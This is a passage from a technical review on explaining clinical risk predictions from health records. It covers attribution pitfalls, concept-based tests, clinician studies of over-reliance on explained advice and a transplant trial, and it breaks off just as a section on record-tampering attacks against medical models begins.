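Removing an entry means different things for different kinds of data. Mincu, Baur and colleagues (2020), in *Concept-based model explanations for Electronic Health Records*, trained a model on hourly intensive care records with 70,770 variables, of which 32,170 were numerical and 38,600 were yes-or-no entries such as drug orders. To score an entry, they set it to zero and measured the change in predicted risk. Zero meant no order for a drug but the population average for a blood result.

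Ranking scores from two such different comparisons against each other may not make sense. Mincu and colleagues warn that researchers have not closely studied how such methods behave on sparse records that mix numerical and yes-or-no entries.

### Negative scores and RETAIN's medication test

A list of reasons for a high risk tends to leave out the entries that lowered it. In the toy model, noradrenaline had a score of −0.43, the second largest of the three in magnitude. If the list shows only positive scores, the doctor sees the two lactate results but doesn't learn that noradrenaline lowered the predicted risk, which is the part of the prediction she would be most likely to distrust.

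Ranking by absolute size keeps entries with large negative values on the list, but the list must then also show each entry's sign. Mincu and colleagues averaged the absolute values of gradients over their patients, and the antibiotic nafcillin ranked fifth. The ranking doesn't show whether nafcillin raised or lowered the predicted risk of kidney injury. An entry that changes from +0.4 to −0.4 between two explanations also keeps its rank, even though its meaning has reversed.

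Choi and colleagues added two groups of drugs to the record of their heart failure patient, from day 219 onwards. Antiarrhythmics steady the heartbeat and anticoagulants prevent clots, and doctors use both for an irregular heartbeat, which this patient had. The drugs received negative scores, especially towards the end of the record, and the predicted risk fell from 24.7% to 21.7%. Choi and colleagues took this to suggest that proper medication can help reduce the patient's risk of heart failure.

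That doesn't follow, because the model learned how often heart failure occurred among patients with and without these drugs on their records, and the two groups may differ in many other ways.

Suppose the drugs do nothing at all. Of 200 patients with an irregular heartbeat, 100 are robust and have a 15% risk of heart failure, and 100 are frail and have a 35% risk. Doctors prescribe the drugs to 80 of the robust patients but only 30 of the frail ones, because they worry about bleeding. Frailty does not appear in the codes. The average risk is then

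- (80 × 15% + 30 × 35%) / 110 = 20.5% with the drugs
- (20 × 15% + 70 × 35%) / 90 = 30.6% without them

A model trained on these patients would correctly predict a lower risk for those on the drugs. Adding the drugs to a frail patient's record would lower his predicted risk by about ten points, even though taking them would not help him.

Choi and colleagues matched their controls to the heart failure patients on sex, age and location, but not on how ill they were, so their data could easily contain differences of this kind. The prediction also fell by 0.17 on the log-odds scale partly because the scores for the valve disease and the irregular heartbeat at the last visit were smaller, not only because of the drugs' own scores. To show that the drugs protect patients, researchers would need a trial, or at least a study that carefully accounts for who gets them.

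### When the order matters more than the result

Agniel, Kohane and Weber (2018), in *Biases in electronic health record data*, measured informative observation in the records of 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals. For 233 of 272 laboratory tests, simply having an order for the test was significantly associated with survival about three years later, after allowing for age, sex and race. Patients who had the test were more likely to die for 211 of these tests and less likely to die for the other 22, such as cholesterol tests at routine checkups.

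The team then compared how well a test's result and its timing predicted survival. Timing included the hour, the day of the week and the interval since the last test of the same kind. It predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of 174 tests, or 68%. This well-known figure excludes 36 tests for which neither result nor timing improved on predictions from age, sex and race. With those included, timing was the better predictor for 56% of 210 tests. For 127 of the 210, the best model used both result and timing.

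As with the extra blood test at 3 am, the time of a white blood cell count predicts survival better than the result. An unusually high or low count can be a sign of illness, but only 85.4% of patients with a normal count at 4 am survived, compared with 91.4% of those with a high count at 4 pm and 93.0% of those with a low count at 4 pm.

Agniel and colleagues used deliberately simple models and data from 2005 and 2006. They also mixed inpatients with outpatients, and the clinical setting explained part of the effect of the hour of a test. In intensive care, a test at 4 am may mean very little. *Using routinely collected clinical data for circadian medicine* points out that hospitals routinely take blood in the early morning so that the results are ready for the ward round. The hour of a test can therefore signal risk in one ward but not in another, and a model that depends on it may do worse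 after a hospital changes its laboratory schedule.

The number of entries in a patient's record is also informative. Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues studied 10,000 patients who had an anesthetic (*Hidden in plain sight*, 2014). Those with severe, life-threatening disease had laboratory results on five times as many days as healthy patients, and drug orders on nearly seven times as many.

Explanations can reveal when a model relies on whether a test was done, not only on its result. The model of Mincu and colleagues had a separate yes-or-no entry for whether each measurement was present in a given hour. When they removed entries one at a time, 14 of the 15 with the largest average effect were these presence entries. The presence of a urea test scored 0.0132, and the urea value scored 0.0087. For creatinine, only the presence entry was in the top 15. These scores are a rough guide, because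 removing a test's presence entry while keeping its value produces a patient with a creatinine result but no creatinine test.

If the model relied on the fact that a test was ordered, the explanation should say so. "Lactate" could mean the order or the result, and most doctors will take it to mean the result. A clearer list for the invented patient would have two lines, "lactate result of 4.1" and "repeat lactate test ordered", each with its own score.

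A developer can separate the effect of a lactate result from the effect of the test having been done by changing the result but keeping the test in the record. Suppose the predicted risk is 35% with a lactate of 4.1, 31% with a normal 1.5, and 22% with no test recorded. Then four percentage points depend on the result and nine on the fact that someone did the test. The changed record is also a possible one, since many lactate tests come back normal.

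The distinction between ordering a test and its result matters most when the result is normal. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) describes a doctor who orders a test because she suspects a dangerous condition. The test comes back normal and she rules the condition out, but the model may still give a high risk because she ordered the test. An explanation that lists the test next to a normal value looks like an error. If it says that the order raised the risk, the doctor can see that the prediction reflects a suspicion she no longer has.

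### Values that nobody measured

Carrying an earlier value forward is one way to fill the 45 empty cells in the invented patient's lactate row, and there are others. With any of them, a contribution score can attribute part of the prediction to a number that nobody measured.

When a test result is missing, the importance an explanation assigns to it depends on how the developer filled in the value. If the developer used the hospital average for every missing result, that importance may mostly reflect the lack of a test. Real results rarely equal the average to several decimal places, so a flexible model can learn to treat that exact number as a sign that nobody ordered the test. The explanation would be more accurate if it listed "not measured" instead of the number.

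Other developers estimate the missing values from the measured ones. *Routine laboratory trajectories predict organ-level complications in cancer* used 39 laboratory measurements, which doctors rarely order all at once, so the team trained a transformer to estimate the missing ones before making predictions. The prediction model could still partly detect which tests a patient had received, and the team ran separate analyses to measure how much this contributed.

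Estimated values can also take credit from real ones. Suppose nobody has measured the invented patient's bilirubin, a marker of liver function, and the software estimates it as

bilirubin = 0.6 + 0.3 × lactate.

Suppose a patient's bilirubin was not measured and is instead estimated, in mg/dL, as 0.6 + 0.3 × lactate. With a lactate of 4.1, the estimate is about 1.8 mg/dL. If the risk model adds 0.2 to the log-odds for each mg/dL of bilirubin above 0.6, bilirubin gets a score of 0.2 × 0.3 × 4.1 ≈ 0.25. That score comes entirely from the lactate result, so the doctor sees two reasons for concern, the liver and the lactate, when the record contains only the lactate.

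An explanation should therefore mark the bilirubin as estimated and preferably add its score of 0.25 to lactate's. A large score on an estimated value is still worth showing, because it means the prediction depends on a test that nobody has done but the doctor can order.

### Treatments as predictors

Models can predict outcomes nearly as well from doctors' actions as from a full record. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues trained models on the items that 973 American hospitals charged for on the first day of 42.9 million stays, along with basic facts about the patient and the admission. A charge shows, for example, that someone ordered a lactate test or gave a blood thinner, but the data contained no test results, vital signs or notes.

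| Outcome | AUROC from charges | AUROC from full records |
|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital | 0.89 | 0.95 |
| Long stay | 0.82 | 0.86 |
| Readmission within 30 days | 0.71 | 0.77 |

The comparison is rough because the figures for full records come from an earlier study, which covered only two hospitals and tuned its models to each. The charge data also stopped at midnight, so the record of a patient who arrived at 11:30 pm covered half an hour.

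Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues argue that a model with similar accuracy may just be "looking over clinician's shoulders" and putting a number on what the doctor already suspects. Their results show that this is possible, but not that any particular model does it. Doctors act on the same blood pressures and lactate results that a full record contains, so a model could get the same information from the measurements or from the doctors' actions. A developer could test a particular model by retraining it without orders and treatments and measuring how much accuracy it loses.

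At the bedside, it would help to mark which reasons are measurements and which are staff actions. An explanation made up mostly of staff actions gives the doctor little independent evidence. It could also start a loop in which a high score leads her to order more tests, and those orders raise the score again.

Future treatments affect a prediction too. If x is the record so far and a is a possible course of treatment, the risk is an average over treatments:

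P(death | x) = Σ_a P(a | x) × P(death | x, a).

Usually without anyone noticing, the model learns P(a | x), the probability of treatment a given patient record x, from how doctors treated similar patients in the past. A list of contributions covers the entries in x but leaves out the treatments assumed in the prediction.

*Boosting the interpretability of clinical risk scores with intervention predictions* (Loreaux, Seneviratne and colleagues, 2022) cites a model that gave pneumonia patients a lower risk of death if they also had asthma. Asthma makes pneumonia more dangerous, but hospitals had treated these patients more aggressively and more of them survived. A doctor who sent such a patient home because of the low score would remove the care that had led to it.

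Loreaux and colleagues propose showing the treatments a model predicts alongside the risk. They trained one recurrent network on the first 24 hours of 18,335 intensive care stays in MIMIC-III to predict death in intensive care and 13 treatments, including ventilation, transfusions and drugs that raise blood pressure. Two men in their early eighties who had just had heart bypass surgery both had a very low predicted risk of death. The network predicted that one would need diuretics, which remove excess fluid. It gave the other a much higher chance of needing a transfusion, extra fluid and drugs to support his blood pressure, and his stay did turn out to be more complicated.

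A doctor who saw only the two risk scores would have thought the men were in much the same position, so the extra information seems useful. But Loreaux and colleagues chose these two patients as illustrations and had not yet tried the display with clinicians. Some forecasts were also weak, with an AUROC of 0.63 for ventilation. And the display doesn't show how much the low risk depends on the treatments, so patient B's risk without a transfusion might be 2% or 40%.

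### Entries that repeat each other

Urea and creatinine both build up in the blood when the kidneys fail, so they tend to rise together. Ranking such variables separately can hide their combined contribution. Suppose a model adds 0.3 to the log-odds for a high creatinine, 0.3 for a high urea, 0.4 for a high lactate and 0.35 for a low blood pressure. A list of the top two contains lactate and blood pressure, although the two kidney measurements together add 0.6.

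Deleting entries one at a time can miss the effect of a pair. Suppose another model raises the predicted risk from 20% to 35% if either creatinine or urea is high. When both are high, deleting either one changes nothing because the other is still high, so each scores zero. Deleting both lowers the risk by 15 points. SHAP does better by giving each entry 7.5 points, but a doctor still has to know to consider the two together.

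Diagnosis codes repeat each other even more. Choi and colleagues needed 25 codes to define heart failure. Before training RETAIN, they used standard groupings to reduce about 14,000 diagnosis codes to 283 groups, and about 151,000 drug codes to fewer than 100. This makes the explanations much shorter but limits them to groups of codes. In the medication test, for instance, the added entry was "antiarrhythmics", which covers several drugs with different effects and risks.

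A developer can instead keep the detailed codes and add up their scores by group afterwards. This works for methods with additive scores, such as SHAP, as long as the explanation also shows when large positive and negative scores within a group cancel out.

Grouping alone doesn't make a list useful. When Mincu and colleagues ranked entries for their kidney injury model by deletion and by gradients, the two lists of 15 had little in common except urea and creatinine. Both methods found these two, which is reassuring because they are closely tied to the definition of kidney injury. But Mincu and colleagues point out that, for the same reason, they don't reveal the cause of the injury or give a clinician anything to act on.

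### Testing a model for a clinical concept

A doctor would rather hear "infection" than a list of antibiotics, temperatures and white cell counts. Mincu and colleagues adapted Testing with Concept Activation Vectors, a method from image recognition, to check whether a recurrent network uses such a concept. The user defines the concept with a set of example patients, so it doesn't have to be one of the model's inputs.

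For infection, they used antibiotics as a stand-in, and the test went as follows:

1. They chose patients who received antibiotics and later developed kidney injury, and matched them with patients who developed it without antibiotics. The two groups were similar in age, sex, length of stay, time to injury and deaths in hospital.
2. They ran the model on both groups and noted its activations, the internal numbers a that it computes at each hour, over the last 24 hours before the injury.
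3. They fitted a linear classifier to separate the two groups by their activations. It yields a direction v, which represents the concept.
4. They counted the concept as encoded if the classifier did significantly better than classifiers trained on shuffled labels.
5. To measure whether the concept was becoming present in a patient, they compared v with the change in his activations over the past day, (a_t − a_(t−24)) · v / |a_t − a_(t−24)|.
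6. To measure influence, they computed ∇h(a_t) · v, where h turns the activations into the predicted risk. This is how fast the risk would change if the activations moved slightly towards the concept.

A concept can be present in a model's activations without influencing its output. *Harrison.Rad 1.5 Technical Report* (2026), about a model that drafts radiology reports, also distinguishes presence from influence. As an additional, stronger check, the model's developers shift the activations along the concept's direction and see whether the answer changes.

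Mincu and colleagues first tested the method on 10,000 artificial time series. They had planted two patterns in the data, each affecting its own five variables and its own outcome. The influence score stayed close to zero for the pattern unrelated to the outcome, and the presence score switched from negative to positive when a pattern began. The test was easy because the data were very simple, but many explanation methods are never tested on data where the correct answer is known.

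They then tested a model that predicts kidney injury 48 hours ahead from MIMIC-III records. Its AUROC was 0.798, compared with 0.5 for random guessing.

| Concept | Accuracy of the classifier | Influence on the predicted risk |
|---|---|---|
| Kidney injury itself | 76–89% | Clearly positive |
| NSAIDs, painkillers that can harm the kidneys | 60–80% | Small and unclear |
| Antibiotics | 61–65% | Present |
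| Sex | About 50% | Not tested |

Kidney injury was a check that the method works at all, since the model's task is to predict it. The result for NSAIDs is less convincing because, shortly before the injury, patients had similar presence scores whether or not they had taken these drugs. The direction may therefore partly represent the approaching injury.

Mincu and colleagues tested whether a model had encoded patients' sex from other data, since sex was not among its inputs. The classifier found no evidence that it had. They do not conclude that the model ignores sex, because the chosen patients may have been too varied or the time window wrong. This limits the method's use in audits, where it can provide evidence that a model has encoded a concept but little evidence that it has not.

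A positive result also needs careful interpretation, because doctors give antibiotics for many reasons and the two groups may differ in something other than infection. The user also makes many choices about patients and time windows, and Mincu and colleagues warn that someone might keep adjusting these choices until the expected concept appears. A clinician assessed their concepts and results, but nobody has yet shown that such explanations help clinicians decide what to do.

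### Concepts discovered or built in

Sparse autoencoders can find concepts that users didn't think to name in advance. They are separate networks that learn to rewrite a model's activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. Researchers then work out what each feature represents by looking at when it is active. *Sparse Autoencoder Decomposition of Clinical Sequence Model Representations* (2026) applied them to a transformer-style model that generates sequences of health record events. Features in the earliest layer mostly detected single codes, while features in a later layer combined many codes into broader clinical concepts.

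*Temporal Island Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Clinical Time-Series Models* (2026) examined 479 such concepts in a model that predicts death in intensive care. When active, 223 of them were associated with significantly higher mortality and 162 with lower mortality. The high-risk concepts included acute kidney injury and dependence on drugs like noradrenaline, which makes medical sense. But these figures link the concepts to patients' outcomes, not to the model's predictions. To show that the model relies on a concept, researchers would have to change the concept's activation and see whether the predicted risk changes.

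*Clinical Concept Centers in LLMs* (2026) lists earlier findings that the dictionaries leave part of the model's activity unexplained and that retraining them on the same data produces different features. After retraining, a doctor could get different concepts for the same patient and risk model.

A concept bottleneck model first estimates a small number of concepts and then predicts the risk from those alone, so no search is needed to find which concepts it used. But the most predictive concepts may mean nothing to a doctor, so *Diverse Concept Proposals for Concept Bottleneck Models* (Brown, Havasi and Doshi-Velez, 2024) proposes generating several sets that predict well and letting an expert choose the one that best matches her expectations. On health records, the method found four of five predefined concepts without being given them in advance. The chosen explanation is faithful because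 the model uses those concepts, but the expert's choice does not make them medically correct, and the data can't show which set is right if several predict equally well.

Developers can also translate the record into concepts before giving it to the model. *TA-RNN-Medical-Hybrid* (Jafari, Zamanifar and Farhadi, 2026) represents diseases with SNOMED, a standard vocabulary of clinical terms, and uses attention weights to show which visits and concepts mattered. The doubts about attention weights still apply, even when the terms are familiar.

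*INTERVenE* (Oded and Shahar, 2026) uses definitions from medical experts to turn raw measurements into named states and trends with start and end times, then trains transformers on those. Each contribution score therefore belongs to a clinical concept. For the invented patient, a single entry such as "lactate rising, hours 6 to 46" could replace three separate results. The experts have to decide beforehand how large an increase counts as rising. If they set the threshold too high, the model never receives the rise from 1.8 to 2.4, so it cannot appear in any explanation.

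## Whether explanations improve clinicians' decisions

An entry such as "lactate rising, hours 6 to 46" is easier to read than three separate results, but it may not change a doctor's decisions, or may make them worse. Most researchers have asked clinicians what they think of explanations, and far fewer have watched them make decisions with and without one.

*The Role of Explanations in AI-Generated Alerts* (Rahman, 2026) gives the full account of the Australian interviews in which clinicians tolerated conflicting reasons for the same alert. Seven doctors and seven nurses, all working in intensive care, looked at a prototype that uses hospital records to warn, up to eight hours ahead, that a patient will set off the hospital's early warning score. For each of two patients, they saw the top three factors from two explanation methods. In one case, one method's top factor was the vital sign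 that set off the alarm, and the other method did not list it.

Trust is calibrated when a clinician relies on a tool as much as its performance warrants. Rahman's team concludes that explanations matter most while clinicians are getting to know a tool, and less once they have seen how often it is right. That is plausible, but the interviews can't show whether explanations calibrate trust. The predictions were correct for both patients, so even a nurse who believed everything on the screen would have looked perfectly calibrated.

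### What the studies measure

Studies of explanations use at least six outcomes. The table runs from the easiest to measure to the one that matters most to patients.

| Outcome | What researchers record | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Ratings of how clear or useful the explanation is | Whether the clinician believes the model |
| Stated trust | Ratings of confidence in the model | Whether she follows its advice |
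| Agreement | How far her decision moves towards the advice | Whether the advice was right |
| Accuracy | How often she is right, or how close she is to an expert's answer | Whether she would catch the model's mistakes |
| Rejecting wrong advice | What she does when the advice is wrong | Whether she would do the same on a busy ward |
| Patient outcomes | Deaths, complications and the care that patients receive | Which part of the tool made the difference |

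Many papers cover only the first two rows of the table. In *Clinical and Behavioral Determinants of Type 2 Diabetes Remission After Bariatric Surgery*, five clinicians at one institution rated SHAP explanations on seven questions, with average ratings between 3.60 and 4.60. The paper sensibly warns that these ratings are not evidence of clinical benefit. *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection* reports that 11 of 12 cardiologists agreed that a SHAP-based report on heartbeats "increases trust", and nine said they would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid. The cardiologists rated finished reports but did not use them to make diagnoses.

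Explanations can raise clinicians' stated trust in a model without visibly affecting their decisions. In *The influence of explainable vs non-explainable clinical decision support systems* (Laxar, Eitenberger and colleagues, 2023), 32 physicians read the charts of 59 critically ill patients and estimated each patient's chance of survival. The physicians then saw a model's estimate, with or without an explanation, and gave a final estimate. Those who got explanations reported a median trust in the system of 7 out of 10, compared with 4 for the others, but they did not move significantly further towards the model's estimate.

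*Quantifying the impact of AI recommendations with explanations on prescription decision making*, from the same year, found a similar gap. Intensive care doctors chose hourly doses of fluid and of a drug that raises blood pressure, on a screen designed to look like a British hospital record. Each doctor worked through 16 cases, which came with either no advice, the doses other doctors had chosen, a model's doses, or the model's doses and a list of the variables behind them. The model's advice changed what the doctors prescribed, but adding the list did not increase its influence. Doctors' ratings of how useful the explanation was also did not predict how much it influenced them.

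Panigutti, Beretta and colleagues (2022) found the opposite for agreement in *Understanding the impact of explanations on advice-taking*. Health workers in their study gave a decision support system's advice more weight when it came with an explanation. Results for trust are also mixed. *Investigating How Clinicians Form Trust in an AI-Based Mental Health Model* summarizes an earlier systematic review in which explanations sometimes raised clinicians' trust, sometimes lowered it and sometimes made no difference. Clear, short and clinically relevant explanations tended to raise trust.

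### A score alone, a chart or a clinical explanation

*Comparison of SHAP and clinician friendly explanations* (2025) compares three formats for a system's advice: the result alone, the result with SHAP scores, and the result with SHAP scores and a clinical explanation. The 63 participants were surgeons and physicians who had prescribed blood products before surgery. They made a decision about each patient, saw the advice in one of the three formats, and decided again. Each format was used for six patients, and the order of the formats varied.

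The study measured acceptance as the weight of advice:

weight of advice = (final decision − first decision) / (advice − first decision).

For example, if a surgeon first wants two units of blood, is advised to order four and settles on three, the weight is 0.5. A weight of 0 means she ignored the advice, and 1 means she adopted it completely.

| Clinicians | Result only | With SHAP | With SHAP and clinical explanation |
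|---|---|---|---|
| Faculty | 0.34 | 0.57 | 0.73 |
| Fellows | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.77 |
| Residents | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.73 |

The clinical explanation produced the highest acceptance, and ratings of trust, satisfaction and usability also rose. The faculty, the most senior group, were the most skeptical of a result with no explanation, but with the full explanation they gave the advice about as much weight as the residents did. In surgical departments, the weight clinicians gave the advice rose only from 0.48 to 0.58, which could easily be due to chance.

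This is good evidence that a clinical explanation makes advice more persuasive. It doesn't show that the clinicians made better decisions, because giving the advice a weight of 0.73 is desirable only if the advice is right, and is dangerous if it is wrong. The comparison also can't separate the effect of the clinical explanation's content from the effect of its format.

The format of an explanation may matter a good deal. *Exploring the Effect of Explanation Content and Format* (2024) tested explanations on medical students and members of the public. Both groups said they understood and trusted explanations from the Occlusion-1 method more than those from SHAP. But when the researchers accounted for format, the only clear difference left was between Occlusion-1 written as text and SHAP drawn as a chart. The participants may simply have preferred text. That preference is a problem when a fluent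 paragraph misstates a reason, such as the direction of noradrenaline's effect in the toy model.

### Accuracy

*Explainable deep learning framework incorporating medical knowledge for insulin titration in diabetes* (He, Ying and colleagues, 2026) measured how accurately clinicians chose insulin doses with and without a model that reads hospital records and recommends a dose. Eight clinicians chose doses for 40 patients in three rounds at least a week apart: without help, with the model's dose, and with the model's dose plus an explanation. The team scored each choice by its distance from a dose that three endocrinologists had agreed on.

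The four junior clinicians, who had one to three years of experience, came significantly closer to the experts' doses with the explained system. The four senior clinicians came little or no closer. Both groups became more confident, which is not clearly an improvement for the senior clinicians.

The study included only eight clinicians, and all completed the three rounds in the same order. They saw the explained version last, after seeing the same patients twice, so some of the gain may have come from practice. The full system's advantage over no help also includes the benefit of seeing the model's dose, which is separate from the explanation.

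Unusually, three specialists reviewed the explanations repeatedly, and the engineers turned their feedback into constraints on the explanation method. The overlap between the method's ten main factors and those the experts would have chosen rose from 58.6% to 80.6%. But the constraints didn't change the model that had picked the dose, so the rise shows that the explanations became more plausible, not more faithful to the model.

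One constraint kept the explanations from overemphasizing missing records. If the model relied on which tests were missing, as many models do, the constraint would hide this from the doctor. Such explanations could well help junior doctors as a teaching aid, by reminding them of the factors an expert would consider. That benefit doesn't depend on whether the explanation describes the model.

In the imaging literature, most of the gain in accuracy seems to come from the prediction rather than the explanation. *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a 2026 review, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons each read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time on their own, 87.7% with a model's prediction, and 88.5% when they also saw a map of the parts of the image that had influenced the prediction. The improvement from adding the map was not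 statistically significant. This experiment was one of only eight studies (15.7%) that the review rated as having a low risk of bias.

An average can also hide differences between people. Nicolson, Bradburn and colleagues (2025) studied how sonographers, who perform ultrasound scans, respond to a model's predictions and explanations. Some sonographers did worse with explanations than without them.

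Other studies found that explained advice improved accuracy, but they showed clinicians only correct advice. Examples are *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* and *Non-task expert physicians benefit from correct explainable AI advice when reviewing X-rays*. In the second, doctors who were not specialists in reading X-rays benefited most. When the advice is always right, following it more often improves accuracy, so an explanation that made doctors follow it without thinking would get the best possible result.

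### When the advice is wrong

For a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a patient has pneumonia, the doctor's accuracy depends on three quantities:

accuracy = p × a + (1 − p) × r.

Here p is the share of advice that is right, a is the share of right advice the clinician follows, and r is the share of wrong advice she rejects. A persuasive explanation is likely to raise a and lower r. The numbers below are invented for illustration.

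| | Follows right advice (a) | Rejects wrong advice (r) | Accuracy if 80% of advice is right | Accuracy if 50% is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No explanation | 75% | 70% | 74% | 72.5% |
| Persuasive explanation | 90% | 40% | 80% | 65% |

At a hospital where the model is right 80% of the time, a study would find that the explanation raised the doctor's accuracy by six percentage points. But out of every 100 pieces of advice, she would now accept 12 wrong ones instead of six. If the model were right only 50% of the time, perhaps because the hospital changed its laboratory schedule, the same explanation would make her decisions worse. With these numbers, the explanation helps only when the model is right more than two thirds of the time.

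Over-reliance means following advice that one should have rejected. The best-known experiment on whether explanations prevent it is *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023), which tested explanations based on images rather than health record entries. According to The Hospitalist, the team randomly assigned 226 clinicians to see a model's predictions with explanations and 231 to see them without. The clinicians were hospital physicians, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 American states. Each read nine descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure and judged whether the cause was pneumonia, heart failure or chronic obstructive pulmonary disease.

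Jabbour and colleagues found that clinicians were 4.4 percentage points more accurate with a standard model that explained its predictions than with no model. Part of that gain came from the prediction itself, so the explanation contributed less than 4.4 points. When the team made the model systematically biased, accuracy was 11.3 points lower than with no model, and explanations did not solve the problem.

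The clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' experiment worked from written cases in a survey and had no patient to examine. An image explanation may also be especially hard to check, since it marks a region without showing which feature of that region affected the prediction. A list of record entries might reveal a bias more easily, for example by putting the patient's age at the top, but this experiment can't show whether it would.

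Nagendran, Festor and colleagues used a more realistic setting in *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour* (2024). They put 19 intensive care physicians in a simulation suite with a mannequin, patient data and an experimenter playing the nurse. Each physician assessed six patients with sepsis and prescribed fluid and a drug to raise blood pressure. They received advice that was safe for some patients and unsafe for others, always with an explanation. The physicians looked at unsafe advice for longer than at safe advice, so they noticed that something was odd, but they did not look at the explanations any more than usual. Where people look is an imperfect guide to what they think, and the sample was small, but the study does not support the idea that doctors turn to the explanation to find out why advice is wrong.

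Perhaps doctors were right not to rely on the explanations, since a list of each input's contribution can look much the same for a sensible dose and a dangerous one. Both lists might include low blood pressure and high lactate, because any model of sepsis would use those values. The list explains why the model recommended the drug at all, but the doctor needs to know whether the dose is too high.

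In a thesis, Orlowska compared clinicians' views of three kinds of explanation for a model that advised whether to admit or discharge COVID-19 patients. The clinicians followed the advice in 86% of cases, although only half of the predictions were correct, so they often followed wrong advice. All three tools gave explanations, so the comparison doesn't show how often clinicians would have followed the same advice without an explanation.

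Researchers in Toronto asked 15 clinicians and a machine learning specialist whether to take a four-month-old baby off a ventilator. A simulated model gave a 60% chance of success, and seven displays described the model and explained its prediction. The researchers deliberately made two of the displays disagree about how much the baby's genetic condition affected the risk, and many participants did not notice. When the interviewer pointed out the contradiction, some assumed there must be a reason they didn't know about, while others became suspicious of the model. Neither experience nor knowledge of machine learning clearly predicted which reaction a participant had.

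The participants also could not tell whether a highlighted factor counted towards the 60% chance of success or the 40% chance of failure. They often assumed the direction based on their own medical knowledge. When a list doesn't show the direction of each factor, a doctor can therefore mistake her own judgment for the model's output and treat it as a second opinion.

Over-reliance on a risk score is harder to test than over-reliance on a diagnosis. If a patient with a predicted 35% risk of death survives, that doesn't make the prediction wrong, because about 65 of every 100 such patients should survive. Experimenters need advice they know is wrong, which is probably why so many of them use diagnoses and doses. For a risk score, they could introduce a known error by giving the model a mistyped lactate, training it on leaked diagnosis codes, or making it consistently underestimate the risk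 for one group of patients. They could then check whether clinicians discount the score more when they see an explanation.

### When explanations helped

*Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, a 2026 review of 57 studies, found 11 in which clinicians' trust matched the AI's competence reasonably well. One of the 11 tested both correct and incorrect advice, and clinicians were better overall at accepting the correct advice and rejecting the incorrect advice when they were given explanations. This result supports the use of explanations and shows that over-reliance is not inevitable. But three of the 11 studies also reported over-reliance or related biases, particularly when clinicians found an explanation very reassuring or were short of time.

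Better calibration was associated with relevant explanations, indications of the model's uncertainty, agreement with clinical reasoning, and feedback on the system's performance. Clinicians ask for most of these in interviews. But agreement with clinical reasoning can mislead, because an explanation of a wrong prediction may also agree with it.

Less experienced clinicians often gain the most, as in the insulin and X-ray studies. They have more to learn from a reminder of what to consider. They are also likely to be the least able to recognize bad advice, so a hospital shouldn't assume from a study in which the advice was correct that explanations are safest for its junior doctors.

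An explanation can also help a doctor judge whether her decision is right, even if it doesn't improve the decision. Digital Health Insights reports an experiment in which explanations written by a language model did not make physicians significantly more accurate than the AI's prediction alone did, but their confidence became better matched to whether they were right. This could be useful, since a doctor who knows she is unsure can ask a colleague or order another test.

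There is a good argument for explanations that point to something the clinician can check, such as the rise in the invented patient's lactate or his single creatinine result. If she repeats the test, the new result is evidence about the patient that doesn't come from the model. She can't verify a contribution of +0.08 this way, because testing the patient doesn't show how the model used lactate.

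In Rahman's interviews, 12 of the 14 clinicians saw explanations as a prompt to review the patient, alongside everything else they knew. Using explanations this way makes over-reliance less likely, if clinicians have time for the review. But none of the experiments above compared checkable facts with contribution scores, so the argument is based on reasoning and on what clinicians say they would do.

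### A trial with patients

*Randomized trial of electronic health record implemented AI risk prediction* (Osmanodja, Spencker and colleagues, 2026) tested a risk score with explanations in routine care. The 76 patients, at the Charité hospital in Berlin, all had a poorly functioning kidney transplant. The model estimated the risk that the transplant would fail within a year. The team hoped that doctors who saw a high risk would discuss dialysis, another transplant or palliative care with the patient in good time.

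The team randomly assigned 36 patients to have their score available in the record and 40 to usual care. Over 12 months, 14 of the 36 (39%) and 16 of the 40 (40%) remembered such a conversation. The groups also did not differ significantly in how patients experienced decisions, in their distress or in their medical outcomes.

The score came with an explanation. Doctors saw a chart of the patient's risk over time, colored red, yellow or green, next to five factors that had contributed to the score. The team also trained the doctors in what data the model used and how well it performed. But the trial compared patients who had both the score and the explanation with patients who had neither, so it can't show what effect, if any, the explanation had on its own.

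In a survey after the trial, one physician reported using the tool at 100% of the relevant visits, while the others reported between 0% and 30%. They said they lacked time, the score had no immediate consequence for treatment, it sat in a separate tab, and no alert appeared when it was high. These figures are the doctors' own estimates and may be inaccurate, but the explanations couldn't affect decisions at visits where the doctors didn't open the tool.

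The trial might also have missed a real effect. The team had planned for 122 patients and expected only 10% to 15% of the control group to have the conversation, but 40% did. Doctors may already have been raising the subject with patients whose kidney function was this poor. The result is compatible with odds of a conversation anywhere from about a third to more than two and a half times the control group's odds.

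The model predicted well, with an AUROC of 0.923 among the trial's patients, although only ten of them lost their transplant. The most influential variables across all patients were the time since the transplant, the number of transplants, creatinine and a related measure of kidney function. A transplant doctor already knows all four and can do little about the first two. Osmanodja and colleagues say that current treatments mostly cannot change the outcomes the model predicts.

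They contrast their result with an American-style "nudge" trial in cancer care, in which clinicians received weekly emails comparing them with their peers, lists of high-risk patients, and text messages before appointments. Those clinicians had more conversations about serious illness, and fewer patients received cancer drugs in their last two weeks of life. Clinicians learned from the prompts when to act and whom to talk to. To find out whether an explanation adds anything to such prompts, researchers would have to give every clinician the same score and prompts, and randomize only the explanation.

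## Attacks that change the predicted risk

The doctors in the Berlin trial could reasonably assume that nobody had tampered with the records behind their patients' scores. A prediction attack is a small, deliberate change to a record that alters the model's prediction. If someone replaced the invented patient's lactate of 4.1 with 1.9, his predicted risk of 35% would probably fall, and the doctor might see him later.

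### Who might alter a record

Samuel Finlayson and colleagues argued in *Adversarial attacks on medical machine learning* (*Science*, 2019) that competing interests in health care, and the billions of dollars at stake, give several parties a reason to manipulate a model. The table is a rough sketch of three cases.

| Motive | Change wanted | Who could make it |
|---|---|---|
| Billing | Patients look sicker, so that an insurer pays more | Staff who choose the codes |
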